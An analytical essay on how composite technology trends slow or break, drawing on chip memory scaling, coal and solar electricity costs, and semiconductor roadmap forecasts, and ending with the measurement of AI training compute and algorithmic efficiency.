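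A chip's area is the sum of its components' areas, so a component that doesn't shrink takes up a growing share as the others do. WikiChip Fuse illustrates this with a hypothetical chip that has 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM.

| Process | Total area, mm² | SRAM area, mm² | SRAM's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-nanometre | 255 | 45 | 18% |
| 5-nanometre | 56 | 12.6 | 22% |
| 3-nanometre | 44 | 12.6 | 29% |

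If the SRAM never shrank again, even infinitely small logic circuits could make the last chip only 3.5 times smaller.

According to LaPedus (2025), in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, TSMC's 2-nanometre process fits about 10% more memory into the same area, up to 38.1 megabits per square millimetre. The memory cells themselves are still 0.021 square micrometres. (Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gives 0.0175, but TSMC's conference presentation had 0.021.) TSMC saved space by connecting 512 cells to each wire instead of 256, so the supporting circuits between the blocks take up less room. This resembles the cleverness component of Moore's decomposition. Intel did shrink its cells, by 12% for the dense version and 23% for the fast one, and its densest blocks now match TSMC's in density.

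Another way around the problem is to stack chips. Since 2022 AMD has bonded an extra SRAM chip on top of some processors. This adds memory without enlarging the processor below, but each added layer of silicon increases the cost.

DRAM density is still growing, but it now doubles only about once a decade (0.03 OOMs a year). In Moore's time, the capacity of a memory chip quadrupled about every three years (0.2 OOMs a year), partly because chips got larger.

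Shorter number formats have eased some of the pressure on memory. The H100 can read 3.4 trillion bytes a second from its DRAM, and the B200 can read 8 trillion. Arithmetic sped up even more, so the number of operations per byte read rose from about 1,200 on the H100 with 8-bit numbers to about 2,500 on the B200 with 4-bit numbers. The number of operations per number read hardly changed, because a byte holds two 4-bit numbers but only one 8-bit number. Shorter formats thus increased both the speed of arithmetic and the effective speed of memory. Both gains will end when the formats reach their limit, so a forecast that subtracts only the arithmetic gain will be too optimistic.

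### Sudden stops and slow ones

In late 2021 a writer on AI hardware argued that when trends in computing stop, they seem to do so suddenly and because of physical limits. Four years later the same writer thought this was still largely true, but less clear in its details. DRAM's growth rate had dropped suddenly, then stayed fairly steady at a much lower level. The writer thought the halt in SRAM might count as a sudden stop, but that it was too early to judge.

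Clock speed is better evidence that component trends stop at physical limits than that they stop suddenly. Voltage departed from Dennard's rule long before 2004, and for years designers compensated by letting chips run hotter. If voltage falls with the square root of feature size while clock speed doubles each generation, power density also doubles each generation, apart from any savings in design. Growth at that rate soon reaches a fixed cooling limit. Voltage scaling had weakened gradually, but clock speed stopped rising within a generation or two because no spare cooling capacity was left.

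There was also some warning that SRAM scaling would slow. Intel's SRAM cells used to shrink to 50–60% of their previous area with each generation, but in a process the company announced before the TSMC results, they shrank only to 70–80%.

The same writer had also expected one of many new memory technologies to become dominant, but later concluded that having ten candidate solutions to a problem helps less than it seems. By then, there was little news of several of the 2021 candidates, and the most promising remedy for DRAM was a conventional one, stacking its cells in three dimensions.

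### The price of a transistor

Cheaper transistors used to lower the price of computation even when they were no faster. If a new process generation doubles transistor density and a finished silicon wafer costs the same, each transistor costs half as much, a gain of 0.3 OOMs. For TSMC's first 3-nanometre process, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 56% more density at a 35% higher cost. That gives about 15% more transistors per dollar, or 0.06 OOMs, which SemiAnalysis called the weakest improvement for a major process in more than fifty years.

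By October 2025 even that gain was in doubt. Hutcheson (2025) wrote in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* that wafer cost per unit of area was rising faster than density, so each transistor was getting more expensive. In January 2026, *Interconnects Beyond Copper* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026) reported that improvements in scaling, power consumption and chip cost had "slowed to a crawl" while customers were buying every advanced chip manufacturers could make.

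The price of an AI operation can fall faster than the price of a transistor if designers get more operations from each transistor. In Cotra's model, operations per dollar grow by 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, or 0.3 orders of magnitude over the roughly two and a half years between TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre processes. Cheaper transistors supplied about a fifth of that growth. The rest had to come from design, software or lower profit margins, and high demand for AI chips gives their sellers little reason to cut margins.

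## Case study: the cost of coal and solar electricity

Moore forecast the number of components on a chip, which is a product of several factors, so larger chips and finer lines kept their full effect after gains from clever design ran out. The cost of electricity is a sum, so a part that stops falling makes up a growing share of the total as the other parts fall. The cost of coal power in the United States fell by a factor of ten between 1902 and 1970, then rose. Solar panels kept getting cheaper even as the main reasons changed, but the cost of installing them fell more slowly and now makes up most of the price of an American rooftop system.

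### What a kilowatt-hour from coal costs

McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, reconstructed the average cost of US coal power from 1882, around the start of the industry, to 2006. They split the cost of a kilowatt-hour into operation, fuel and capital:

cost = OM + (COAL + TRANS)/(ρ × η) + (SC × CRF)/(CF × 8,760).

The fuel term is the price of delivered coal divided by the electricity it yields. The earliest plants turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity, so they burned more than 9 pounds of coal per kilowatt-hour. A plant with 33% efficiency burns 0.86 pounds.

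The capital term spreads the cost of building the plant over its output, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. CRF, the capital recovery factor, is the fraction of a construction loan that the owner pays each year to clear the debt and interest in n years at interest rate r:

CRF = r(1 + r)^n / ((1 + r)^n − 1).

At 6% interest over 30 years, the capital recovery factor (CRF) is 7.3%, so a plant that costs $1,500 per kilowatt and produces 75% of its maximum output has a capital cost of 1.7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

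The table defines the terms and shows how much each one changed the total, in cents per kilowatt-hour at 2006 prices.

| Term | Meaning | 1902–1970 | 1970–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OM | Operation and maintenance | −2.94 | +0.17 |
| COAL | Price of coal at the mine | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| TRANS | Price of transporting it | −0.71 | −0.29 |
| ρ | Energy per pound of coal | +1.01 | +0.25 |
| η | Plant efficiency | −15.04 | +0.02 |
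| SC | Construction cost per kilowatt | −3.38 | +1.54 |
| r | Interest rate | +0.20 | +0.24 |
| CF | Capacity factor (share of maximum output) | −7.03 | −0.08 |
| Total | | −27.24 | +1.76 |

The total cost fell from about 30 cents to 3, then rose to nearly 5. Efficiency and the capacity factor accounted for 81% of the fall, and both are fractions that can't exceed 100%. Construction costs fell by a factor of 5.4 but accounted for only 12% of the decline. Their share would have been much larger if the other costs had not fallen at the same time, so these shares can't be used as fixed growth rates in a forecast.

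McNerney and colleagues had no data on operating costs before 1938, so they assumed these costs were 21% of the fuel cost. They also found no separate record of the cost of coal power, so they checked their total against the average price of electricity from all sources, which changed similarly over time.

### Ten years of hidden stall

The average efficiency of coal plants rose more than tenfold over the industry's first 80 years, then stayed at 32–34% from about 1960. The stall was hard to see in the total cost of electricity because operation, fuel and capital costs all kept falling until about 1970, after which all three rose.

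Fuel costs rose by 70% between 1970 and 1974. An oil embargo and an expected miners' strike had pushed up the price of coal, and plants were no longer getting more efficient, which would have offset part of the increase. Between 1968 and 1978, the price of coal alone raised the cost of a kilowatt-hour by 64%, and the total cost more than doubled.

Coal plant construction costs per kilowatt doubled between 1970 and 1987, and nobody has fully explained why. New laws required pollution controls, but Joskow and Rose, whose estimates the coal study uses, found that sulphur scrubbers added only about 15% to the cost of a plant and cooling towers about 6%. Generating units also got smaller, which may have raised the cost per kilowatt by 40%, although that estimate depends heavily on how researchers group the plants. Longer construction times and lower productivity among builders also raised costs.

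Extending the 1902–1970 trend would have predicted a cost of 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2006. Subtracting efficiency's 55% share of the decline, roughly as Moore subtracted cleverness, raises the prediction to 1.8 cents. The actual cost was 4.9 cents, higher than in 1970, so even a forecast of no further progress would have been too low. Removing a stalled component from a forecast does not account for other components whose trends reverse.

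### Why efficiency stopped rising

A plant's efficiency is itself the product of a thermodynamic limit and the share of it that remains after losses. The temperature and pressure of the steam set the limit, which is about 46% for typical designs. Losses in the boiler, turbine, generator and pumps leave about 70% of that, or 32%. Each loss is already small, between 3% and 13%, and removing all of them would only raise efficiency to 46%. Raising the limit requires hotter steam at higher pressure, which brings steeply diminishing returns and needs metals that can withstand those conditions.

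American utilities tried using hotter steam in supercritical boilers, which keep water at such high pressure that it turns into steam without boiling. These made up 63% of new US coal installations from 1970 to 1974 (Yeh and Rubin, 2007, *A centurial history of technological change and learning curves*). But the boiler tubes suffered from metal fatigue, and frequent breakdowns wiped out much of the saving on fuel. Weaker demand for new capacity in the late 1970s also favoured smaller plants, where supercritical boilers are less worthwhile. By the early 1980s, US utilities had gone back to ordinary boilers, and the best new plants were 37–38% efficient, down from 40% in 1960.

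European and Japanese companies kept developing supercritical boilers, and in the 1990s their plants reached 42–44% efficiency. Coal was more expensive there, so the fuel savings justified a costlier boiler. The stall in American plant efficiency was therefore partly an economic choice.

The choice affected only a small remaining gain, though. The efficiency of the best US plants had risen from 8% in 1900 to 40% in 1960, or 0.7 OOMs in 60 years. Going from 40% to 44% added 0.04 OOMs and took more than three decades. Diminishing returns had ended most of the growth everywhere, and the price of coal determined whether the remaining improvement was worth paying for.

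Changing the dataset can hide the plateau. Yeh and Rubin fitted a curve to the best American plants in the early decades and the best plants worldwide in the later ones. In one version, they left out the plateau years and found that efficiency improved by 3.8% with each doubling of the world's coal capacity. This result reasonably describes what engineers could achieve, but it would have misled anyone forecasting the cost of American electricity.

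### The fluctuating floor

With efficiency flat, fuel costs mainly followed the price of coal. McNerney and colleagues found no long-term trend in that price over more than a century, and statistical tests could not distinguish its movements from a random walk. They argue that because people can buy and store coal, if a price rise were predictable, speculators would buy now, raising today's price until the predictable rise vanished. The cost of building a plant depends more on accumulated knowledge, so it can fall steadily for decades.

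From this they infer that the cost of coal power has a fluctuating floor. If construction costs fell again as they did before 1970, the total cost would fall at first. Fuel would then become the largest part, and the total would rise and fall with the price of coal. Fuel and capital have each made up somewhat less than half of the cost since 1984, so even free power plants would only cut it roughly in half. Raising average efficiency from 33% to 43% would lower the floor by only 23%.

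"Floor" is a slightly misleading word here, because the price of coal follows a random walk and has no level that it tends to return to. The price could drift down for decades, but a forecaster has no reason to expect that. The floor also applies only to coal plants, and buyers can switch to electricity that needs no fuel.

### Solar modules

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, applied a similar method to solar modules, the panels that installers put on roofs and in fields. In words, their equation is

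cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) / (watts per module × yield).

Yield is the fraction of production that isn't faulty. Manufacturers make solar cells from thin slices of silicon called wafers. The silicon cost depends on the wafers' area and thickness, the price of silicon and how much of it is wasted. The cost of other materials, such as glass, grows with area. Factory costs cover labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment. Per module, they scale with factory size to the power −0.27, so doubling a factory's output cuts them by 17%. Efficiency determines the watts per module, so raising it lowers every term in the solar equation, whereas in the coal equation it lowers only the fuel term.

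| Cause | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 | Share of fall, 1980–2001 | Share of fall, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module efficiency | 8% | 13% | 15.2% | 24% | 12% |
| Other materials, cost per area | – | – | – | 22% | 14% |
| Silicon price, $ per kg | 126 | 36 | 26 | 18% | 3% |
| Silicon used, cm of thickness including waste | 0.25 | 0.086 | 0.04 | 15% | 8% |
| Wafer area, cm² | 90 | 156 | 243 | 11% | 16% |
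| Factory size, MW a year | 1 | 13 | 1,000 | 8% | 36% |
| Yield | 75% | 86% | 95% | 7% | 7% |
| Factory costs at a fixed size | – | – | – | −5% | 4% |
| Module cost per watt (2015 dollars) | $29.07 | $4.08 | $1.08 | 100% | 100% |

To calculate each improvement's share of the fall in cost, Kavlak and colleagues multiply the logarithm of the improvement by an average of the costs it affects, then divide by the total fall. Between 2001 and 2012, for example, efficiency rose by a factor of 1.17, whose natural logarithm is 0.156. Efficiency affects all the costs, which averaged $2.21 a watt over the period by their method. Multiplying the two gives $0.35, or 12% of the $3.00 fall.

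After 2001, efficiency gains slowed from 0.010 to 0.006 OOMs a year, and the price of silicon hardly contributed to the fall in cost any more. Yet the total cost per watt fell faster, by 0.052 OOMs a year compared with 0.041 before. Larger factories accounted for much of the difference. With factories at their 2001 size, the equation gives a cost of $1.74 a watt in 2012 instead of $1.08.

This resembles substitution, but there is little sign that manufacturers built larger factories because efficiency gains had slowed. They were preparing for growing demand, which governments had encouraged with subsidies. The gains from larger factories also diminish. Another tenfold increase in size would have cut the 2012 cost by only about 16%.

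When a component's price falls quickly, further reductions can become unimportant to the total cost. Silicon made up 37% of the cost in 1980 but 14% in 2012, so even free silicon would have saved only about a seventh of the total in 2012. A stall in the silicon price would have slowed the fall in total cost far less in 2012 than in 1980.

Kavlak and colleagues suggest that solar costs fell steadily because many causes contributed. No single cause accounted for more than 23% of the decline over the whole period, while efficiency accounted for 55% of the decline in coal's costs. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The decomposition uses data from only three years, so it can't show a short stall, and it leaves out the silicon shortage between 2005 and 2008, when prices surged. The shares also depend on the cost model. Nemet had earlier attributed 46% of the fall up to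 2001 to larger factories, whereas Kavlak and colleagues find 8%.

### Everything except the module

Customers pay for a working system, which also needs an inverter (which converts a panel's current for household use), mounting equipment, wiring, labour and permits. Suppose these other items had cost a constant $3 a watt since 1980, while module costs followed the table above and then kept falling at the 2001–2012 rate.

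| Year | Module | Everything else | Total | Constant part's share | Fall in total since previous row, OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | $29.07 | $3.00 | $32.07 | 9% | – |
| 2001 | $4.08 | $3.00 | $7.08 | 42% | 0.031 |
| 2012 | $1.08 | $3.00 | $4.08 | 74% | 0.022 |
| 2023 | $0.29 | $3.00 | $3.29 | 91% | 0.009 |

Module costs fall faster after 2001, but the total falls more slowly. In 1980 a forecaster could have ignored the constant part of the total. By 2023 it is nearly the whole price, so further progress on modules can lower the total by at most 9%. The forecast tests on solar costs used module prices alone, so they would not have shown this slowdown.

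Prices for American rooftop solar systems have followed a milder version of this pattern. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *U.S. Distributed Solar and Storage* (2025), they fell fastest until 2014, mainly because modules got cheaper. Since then they have fallen by $0.10 to $0.20 a watt per year, mostly because other costs fell, though they were roughly flat from 2023 to 2024. The median home system cost $4.00 a watt in 2024. Modules and inverters made up about 20% of that, so if both had been free, the system would still have cost about $3.20 a watt.

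Much of the remainder consists of soft costs, such as finding customers, installation labour, permits, loan fees and profit. Physics doesn't fix these costs at their current level. MIT News' *To improve solar and other clean energy tech, look beyond hardware* reports that soft costs in Germany are about half of those in the United States. But soft costs have been slow to change. Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanisms of hardware and soft technology evolution*, found that countries share improvements in installation and permitting less readily than improvements in hardware, so early differences between countries persisted.

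Soft costs also depend partly on the hardware, because more efficient modules need less area for the same power, which saves on labour and mounting. Module efficiency doubled between 1980 and 2017, which reduced the cost of a whole system by 17%, and about 40% of that saving came through lower soft costs. Better installation methods, permitting and other "soft technology" contributed only 10–15% of the total decline since 1980. If module efficiency stopped improving, one source of soft-cost reductions would therefore end. Adding separate trends for hardware and soft costs would miss this dependence.

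### When cheaper plants stop making cheaper electricity

Large solar farms avoid many of the costs of rooftop systems. Their installed cost worldwide has fallen by 87% since 2010, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), cited in pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026). In 2025 it fell by 6%, to $0.67 a watt. Yet PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* reports that the average cost of electricity over a plant's lifetime rose by about 1% that year, to $44 per megawatt-hour.

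Interest rates can produce this kind of divergence. A solar farm burns no fuel, so most of its cost is the capital term from the coal equation. On a 30-year loan, raising the interest rate from 5% to about 5.6% increases annual payments by more than 6%, enough to cancel a 6% fall in the cost of the plant. IRENA's director-general writes in the foreword to Dardour, Ayres and Zamora's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (2026) that in many markets the cost of capital now holds solar and wind back more than technology does.

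The research firm BloombergNEF, which uses a different benchmark, found that the cost of solar electricity rose 6% in 2025, after forecasting a fall. Its analyst Jenny Chase told PV Tech that module prices were no longer a major influence (*Solar LCOE saw 'anomalous' 6% rise between 2024 and 2025*, 2026). She pointed to financing costs and to curtailment, in which grid operators tell solar farms to cut output because too many are producing at once. Curtailment gets worse as solar power grows. Cheap modules have therefore helped increase the cost of curtailment, and further cuts in module prices can't remove it.

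According to pv magazine's *Solar LCOE to fall 30% by 2035, says BloombergNEF* (2026), Chase regards the rise as an anomaly, and BloombergNEF expects costs to fall by 30% by 2035. That would be a fall of about 0.015 OOMs a year, compared with about 0.037 OOMs a year from the start of the decade to 2025, including the recent rise.

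## What forecasters saw before the breaks

A trend's limits look obvious once it has broken, so the fair way to judge warnings is to read what people wrote before the break, including the warnings that turned out to be wrong.

The chip industry left an unusually full record. Its joint roadmap, the ITRS, set out what chips would need over the next 15 years, with a new edition every two years and smaller updates in between. Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues (2002), in *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, report that 839 experts worked on the 2001 edition.

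### Clock speeds in four editions

The table compares the highest clock speeds that four editions projected, in gigahertz, with what manufacturers achieved.

| Year | 1999 edition | 2001 edition | 2005 edition | 2007 edition | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2.1 | 1.7 | – | – | about 2 |
| 2005 | 4.15 | 5.2 | – | – | just under 4 |
| 2007 | – | 6.7 | – | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 2009 | – | 9.6 | over 12 | 5.5 | about 5 |
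| 2013 | – | 19.3 | over 22 | 7.5 | 5.5 |

The 1999 figures come from Robertson's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001), and the 2005 edition's figure for 2009 comes from Berkeley Lab's *The MANYCORE Revolution* (2009). The 2001 edition's figure for 2009 is interpolated. The last figure for the 2005 edition and the last two for the 2007 edition are calculated from the growth rate that each edition assumed. The actual speeds are those of Intel's processors up to 2005 and of the fastest server processors after that. Intel's desktop chips stayed near 4 GHz.

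The oldest forecast, from the 1999 roadmap, was the most accurate. It projected that clock speeds would grow by about 19% a year, and its figure for 2005 was within about 10% of the actual speed. The 2001 edition raised that figure by a quarter. The 2005 edition appeared after clock speeds had stopped rising, yet it projected more than 12 GHz for 2009, about 2.4 times the actual speed. In September 2006, Keast (2006) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory told a conference that processor speeds had stalled for the first time in 35 years.

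Andrew Kahng, an engineer who had worked on the roadmap for more than 17 years, describes in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* how the roadmap's long-run growth rate for clock speed came down. The next table lists the reasons he gives.

| Edition | Growth a year | OOMs a year | Reason for the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2001 | 41% | 0.15 | – |
| 2001 | 17% | 0.07 | Pipeline stages could hardly get shorter |
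| 2007 | 8% | 0.03 | A limit on power per chip |
| 2011 and 2013 | 4% | 0.02 | Faster transistors leaked too much |

The 41% is the historical growth rate, equal to a doubling with every two-year chip generation. The 1999 figures for 2001 to 2005 were already well below it. The 17% is the growth from faster transistors alone, and the 2001 tables switched to it only around 2005. Each cut reduced the growth rate by about half or slightly more. ITRS's *System Drivers Abstract* (2013) kept the last rate, starting from 5.5 GHz.

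### Why power came late

The 2001 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) stated that clock speeds could no longer double with each generation, and gave three pipeline-related reasons. Chips can't form a clean clock pulse shorter than 6 to 8 gate delays. The circuits that separate one pipeline stage from the next take up 1 to 3 gate delays, so shorter stages waste a larger share of each cycle. A cycle shorter than 14 to 16 gate delays leaves too little time for useful work.

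These reasons did not include power, although the same chapter discussed it in the next few paragraphs. According to the chapter, processors that kept using existing techniques would exceed the power limit of their packaging more than 20-fold by the end of the roadmap's period. The projected clock speeds in the table still rose to 28.8 GHz in 2016.

Multiplying the roadmap's own projections shows the conflict. Between 2001 and 2016, features were due to shrink 5.9-fold, which raises capacitance per unit of area by about the same factor. Clock speed was due to rise 17-fold and voltage to fall from 1.1 to 0.4 volts. Switching power grows with capacitance, clock speed and the square of the voltage, so power density would have risen by

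5.9 × 17 / (1.1/0.4)² = 13 times.

Chip area was supposed to stay constant, and Allan and colleagues give the allowed power as 130 watts in 2001 and 288 watts in 2016, an increase by a factor of 2.2. Switching alone would therefore have used six times the allowed power, even if voltage had fallen on schedule. Dividing 28.8 GHz by six gives 4.8 GHz, which is close to what manufacturers achieved. The match is partly luck, since voltage fell much less than planned and designers found other ways to save power.

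Separate working groups wrote the tables for transistors, design and packaging, which may explain why the conflict persisted. Each group could keep its own component on trend on paper because the power limit applied to all the components together. Kahng's slides, *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002), show that the transistor group assumed the threshold voltage would fall from 0.19 to 0.003 volts and leakage would rise a thousandfold. An interim update, *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2000), had warned that the groups' tables didn't all agree.

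The clock-speed projections even made the power problem worse. Allan and colleagues explain that engineers had required future transistors to keep up the past growth in clock speed, and transistors that fast needed very thin insulation and leaked a lot of current.

The 2005 ITRS mentioned heat as a reason not to make pipelines very deep, but the same passage lowered the minimum clock cycle from 16 gate delays to 12, which allowed clocks to run a third faster. The 2007 edition was the first to treat maximum power as a limit on clock speed itself, noting that it had levelled off at about 120 watts. With clock speeds growing more slowly, the transistor group could lower its own target from 17% to 13% a year. By 2011 the group had found that even 13% meant too much leakage.

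Dennard's 1974 paper on transistor scaling noted that leakage below the threshold voltage does not scale as engineers would like. In 1995 Davari, Dennard and Shahidi published guidelines for shrinking transistors up to 2004, and judged that leakage would cause relatively little trouble until then. So engineers knew which component trend would fail and roughly when, but the industry's combined forecast didn't include that failure.

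### Targets as well as forecasts

A researcher who later compared the editions found these projections puzzling. He or she emailed several people in the industry to ask whether the earlier roadmaps had failed to foresee the end of rising clock speeds, or whether the industry had set ambitious targets and held on to them until defeat was inevitable. Most who replied explained the physics. Only Robert Dennard addressed the question, and he declined to separate wishful thinking from hard facts. "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game," he wrote, adding that Texas Instruments had quit much too early.

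The documents support reading the roadmap as either a forecast or a challenge to the industry. The foreword to ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) says that the roadmap "predicts the main trends" over 15 years. Allan and colleagues, who helped write that edition, say they put it together "in the spirit of a challenge", to work out what the industry would have to develop to stay on Moore's law. The 2000 update used the most optimistic of three scenarios for line widths.

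Kahng gives the clearest example of a target presented as a projection. By 2007 the clock speeds of real products had visibly flattened. The group still chose to project 8% growth because it felt that projecting zero growth would stall work on transistors and circuits that other kinds of chip needed. To keep power flat, it had to assume that design improvements would cut the chip's switching activity by 5% every year, a reduction Kahng calls "magic".

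The roadmap's errors therefore came from ambition as well as ignorance, and they exaggerate how badly engineers understood the technology. Kahng's 2002 slides include a more cautious "without innovation" scenario from the 2000 update, in which clock speed doubled every four years until 2005 and every six years after that. This was still too fast after 2005, but much closer than the official table's rate. An outsider who took that table for the experts' best guess would have overestimated clock speed in 2013 by a factor of 3.5.

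Another reason targets are a poor guide to breaks is that an organisation that exists to keep a trend going has little reason to forecast its end, so its projections will tend to change only after the products have changed.

### Predicted ends that did not come

Dennard's remark about losing bets had precedents in optical lithography, the use of light to draw patterns on chips. Engineers had several times expected the method to fail. In 1995 Moore told a lithography conference that he saw no way for conventional optics to print lines finer than 0.18 micrometres, because that would require light of such short wavelengths that almost everything absorbs it. He admitted that "some of us" had predicted the same kind of limit at one micrometre, but this time he thought the problems with materials were fundamental.

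Six years later, according to Kahng's slides, the roadmap projected that optical lithography would last until the 65-nanometre generation. *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2013) still included plans to use it for lines and gaps of 22 nanometres. The light had a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and manufacturers got around its limits by filling the gap below the lens with liquid and building up each pattern in several steps. The resulting features were eight times finer than Moore's limit, so about 67 times as many fit in the same area. The intended replacement, extreme ultraviolet light, was late because its sources were too weak and other parts of the system weren't ready.

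The roadmap also gave a broader warning about transistor density. Its tables used red to mark any requirement with no known solution, and engineers called these entries red bricks. The 1999 edition warned of a "red brick wall" at 100 nanometres that could block further shrinking by 2005. The 2001 edition moved the date up to 2003. Manufacturers got past 100 nanometres and kept introducing a new generation about every two years, as they had since the 1990s.

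The industry solved some of the red problems and kept going without solving others. The insulation under the transistor's gate was becoming so thin that current leaked through it. The 2001 edition of the roadmap predicted that some chips would need a new material by about 2005, and Intel launched chips with one in 2007. For the insulation between wires, the roadmap called for materials with a dielectric constant (a measure of how strongly neighbouring wires interfere) as low as 1.5, but by 2013 the industry had found nothing suitable below 2. Density kept rising anyway. In 2001 a roadmap leader told Robertson that a few of the red problems had gone, but most remained and some had moved a year or more into the future.

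Density growth eventually slowed. According to the 2013 roadmap, each generation from 2007 onward fitted 1.6 times as many transistors into the same area as the one before, instead of twice as many. With a new generation every two years, density grew by 0.10 OOMs a year instead of 0.15. Tech Design Forum's *Latest ITRS underlines slowdown in interconnect and IC scaling* adds that the spacing of a processor's finest wires stayed the same from 2010 to 2013.

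The 2005 edition predicted this slowdown, estimating that the layout rules needed to print such fine patterns would limit the gain to between 1.7 and 1.8 times per generation. This was a much better forecast than the prediction of a wall, probably because it started from a specific cause and estimated the size of the effect.

Moore also worried in 1995 about the rising price of chipmaking equipment. A machine for making chips had cost about $12,000 in 1968, and he expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years, an increase of about 27% a year, or 0.10 OOMs. The industry's revenue grew by about 17% a year in the 1990s, according to the 2013 roadmap. At those rates, the price of equipment more than doubles relative to revenue every ten years.

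Revenue growth couldn't speed up for long either, because even on its existing trend the industry would make up 1% of the world economy by about 2005 and 10% by 2025. Moore thought this problem was at least as serious as the technical ones.

Yet density kept rising at the same pace for more than another decade. The new machines processed no more wafers an hour than the old ones, but each wafer had 16 times the area, so equipment cost about 60 times as much per unit of silicon. Finer lines had raised density about 500-fold, if they kept to the rate Moore measured in 1975. So the equipment cost per transistor was still falling, even as factories became more expensive.

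### Testing the warning signs

The real breaks and the false alarms suggest that the most reliable warning sign was a component close to a limit that engineers could calculate. Moore calculated how much empty space was left on a chip, the 2001 roadmap calculated how short a pipeline stage could get, and thermodynamics limits the efficiency of a coal plant. In all three cases, the component's growth nearly stopped.

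The same reasoning failed for optical lithography. No method can use more than all the space on a chip, but the lithography limit applied only to drawing a pattern in one step, and engineers could use several.

Engineers sometimes keep a composite trend going by using up a limited margin elsewhere. Chip designers let processors run hotter for years, and Intel cancelled at least one, Tejas, because of its power consumption, according to Berkeley Lab. In this case, rising heat correctly signalled that the trend would break. But chips had also been approaching their power limits in the 1980s, and the trend continued because the industry switched to CMOS. A forecaster therefore also has to ask whether a replacement technology is ready.

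In the 1995 edition of a textbook on digital circuits, Jan Rabaey wrote that power was becoming the dominant concern again, and that this time no new technology seemed to be on its way. The sentence was still in the 2003 edition. A reader who stopped expecting faster clocks in 1995 would have been right about the cause but nine years early. At the historical rate, clock speeds rose more than twentyfold in that time.

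Steps with no known solution were too common to be informative. A table that looks 15 years ahead will have red entries in its later columns even when the trend is healthy, because nobody has yet worked on those problems. A missing step matters only if the trend can't continue without it. Density could rise without better insulation between wires, but clock speed could not keep rising without the 25-fold improvement in power management that Kahng's 2002 slides listed as necessary by 2016.

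Of these signs, costs outgrowing revenue has been the worst guide to timing. Moore's warning came 12 years before density growth slowed, and according to the roadmap, that slowdown had a mixture of technical causes. Comparing costs with revenue also leaves out what the money buys. A rising cost per transistor would be a better sign, but Hutcheson did not report one until 2025.

People may also change the metric when the old one stops looking good. According to a 2001 footnote in the roadmap, processor marketing would have to shift from clock speed to "throughput" or "utility". Clock speeds stalled about three years later. But a metric can change because progress is accelerating. Allan and colleagues report that the industry stopped defining its generations by memory chips, which had quadrupled in capacity every three years, after the technology for making microprocessors began to advance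 faster.

The table sorts the cases by what happened next.

| Sign | Growth stopped or slowed sharply | The trend continued for years |
|---|---|---|
| Component near a calculable limit | Chip layout, 1975; pipeline stages, 2001; coal plant efficiency, around 1960 | Optical lithography at 1 micrometre and at 0.18 |
| Another quantity running out | Power and clock speed, around 2004 | Power in the 1980s, before CMOS |
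| Required step with no known solution | Power management and clock speed, 2001 | The 100-nanometre wall, 1999 and 2001 |
| Costs outgrowing revenue | – | Chip factories, 1995 |
| Change of metric | Clock speed to throughput, 2001 | Memory generations to line widths, around 2001 |

Three of the five cases in the first row ended in a break. If they were a random sample, and the forecaster began with no opinion about the true rate of breaks, a 90% interval for that rate would run from 27% to 85%. The other rows have only one or two cases each.

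The sample isn't random either. Almost all the cases come from one industry, and several rows are about the same stall in clock speed. People remember breaks and famous false alarms but don't record the years in which a sign appeared and nothing happened. The signs also come from the same cases used to test them, so some agreement is guaranteed.

Single cases can still refute general claims. Clear written warnings preceded the stall in clock speed, so breaks do not always come as a surprise. The red brick wall shows that years of uninterrupted progress can follow even after hundreds of experts compile a long list of unsolved problems. None of these signs would obviously have warned a forecaster in 1965 that coal plant construction costs were about to stop falling and then double.

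Forecasters can learn more from the record about where a trend may break than about when. A forecaster who finds one of these signs has a reason to widen the projected range for that component and to check whether the projections for all the components can be true at once. Multiplying out the 2001 tables would have taken a few minutes and shown forecasters more than any of the separate trends did.

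## Measurements of what drives AI progress

Voltage, clock speed and line width all have units, so anyone could multiply the figures in the chip roadmap's tables to calculate the combined trend. Training compute is the only component of AI progress that has a unit, and researchers have to estimate the others.

### Training compute

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold (0.70 orders of magnitude) a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

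Spending and prices provide a check on the measured growth in training compute. Training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year (0.54 OOMs), and the performance of AI chips per dollar is growing by 49% a year (0.17 OOMs). These two components share a unit, so they can be added, giving 0.72 OOMs a year, or 5.2-fold. This is close to the measured growth, but partly by luck, because the price figure covers only the years since 2023. Cotra's model had the two components together growing by only 0.27 OOMs a year.

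### Estimating algorithmic efficiency

Developers rarely run an old training method at full scale to find out how much more compute it needs than a newer one, so most researchers infer the efficiency gain from existing models.

*The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho for Epoch AI, describes two ways to measure algorithmic progress. The simpler way is to pick a level of capability and measure how fast the compute needed to reach it has fallen. The other is to fit a statistical model to the performance, compute and release dates of many models. In 2024 Ho and colleagues used the second method on hundreds of language models. Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed halves every eight months comes from that study, which also estimated that efficiency rose by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

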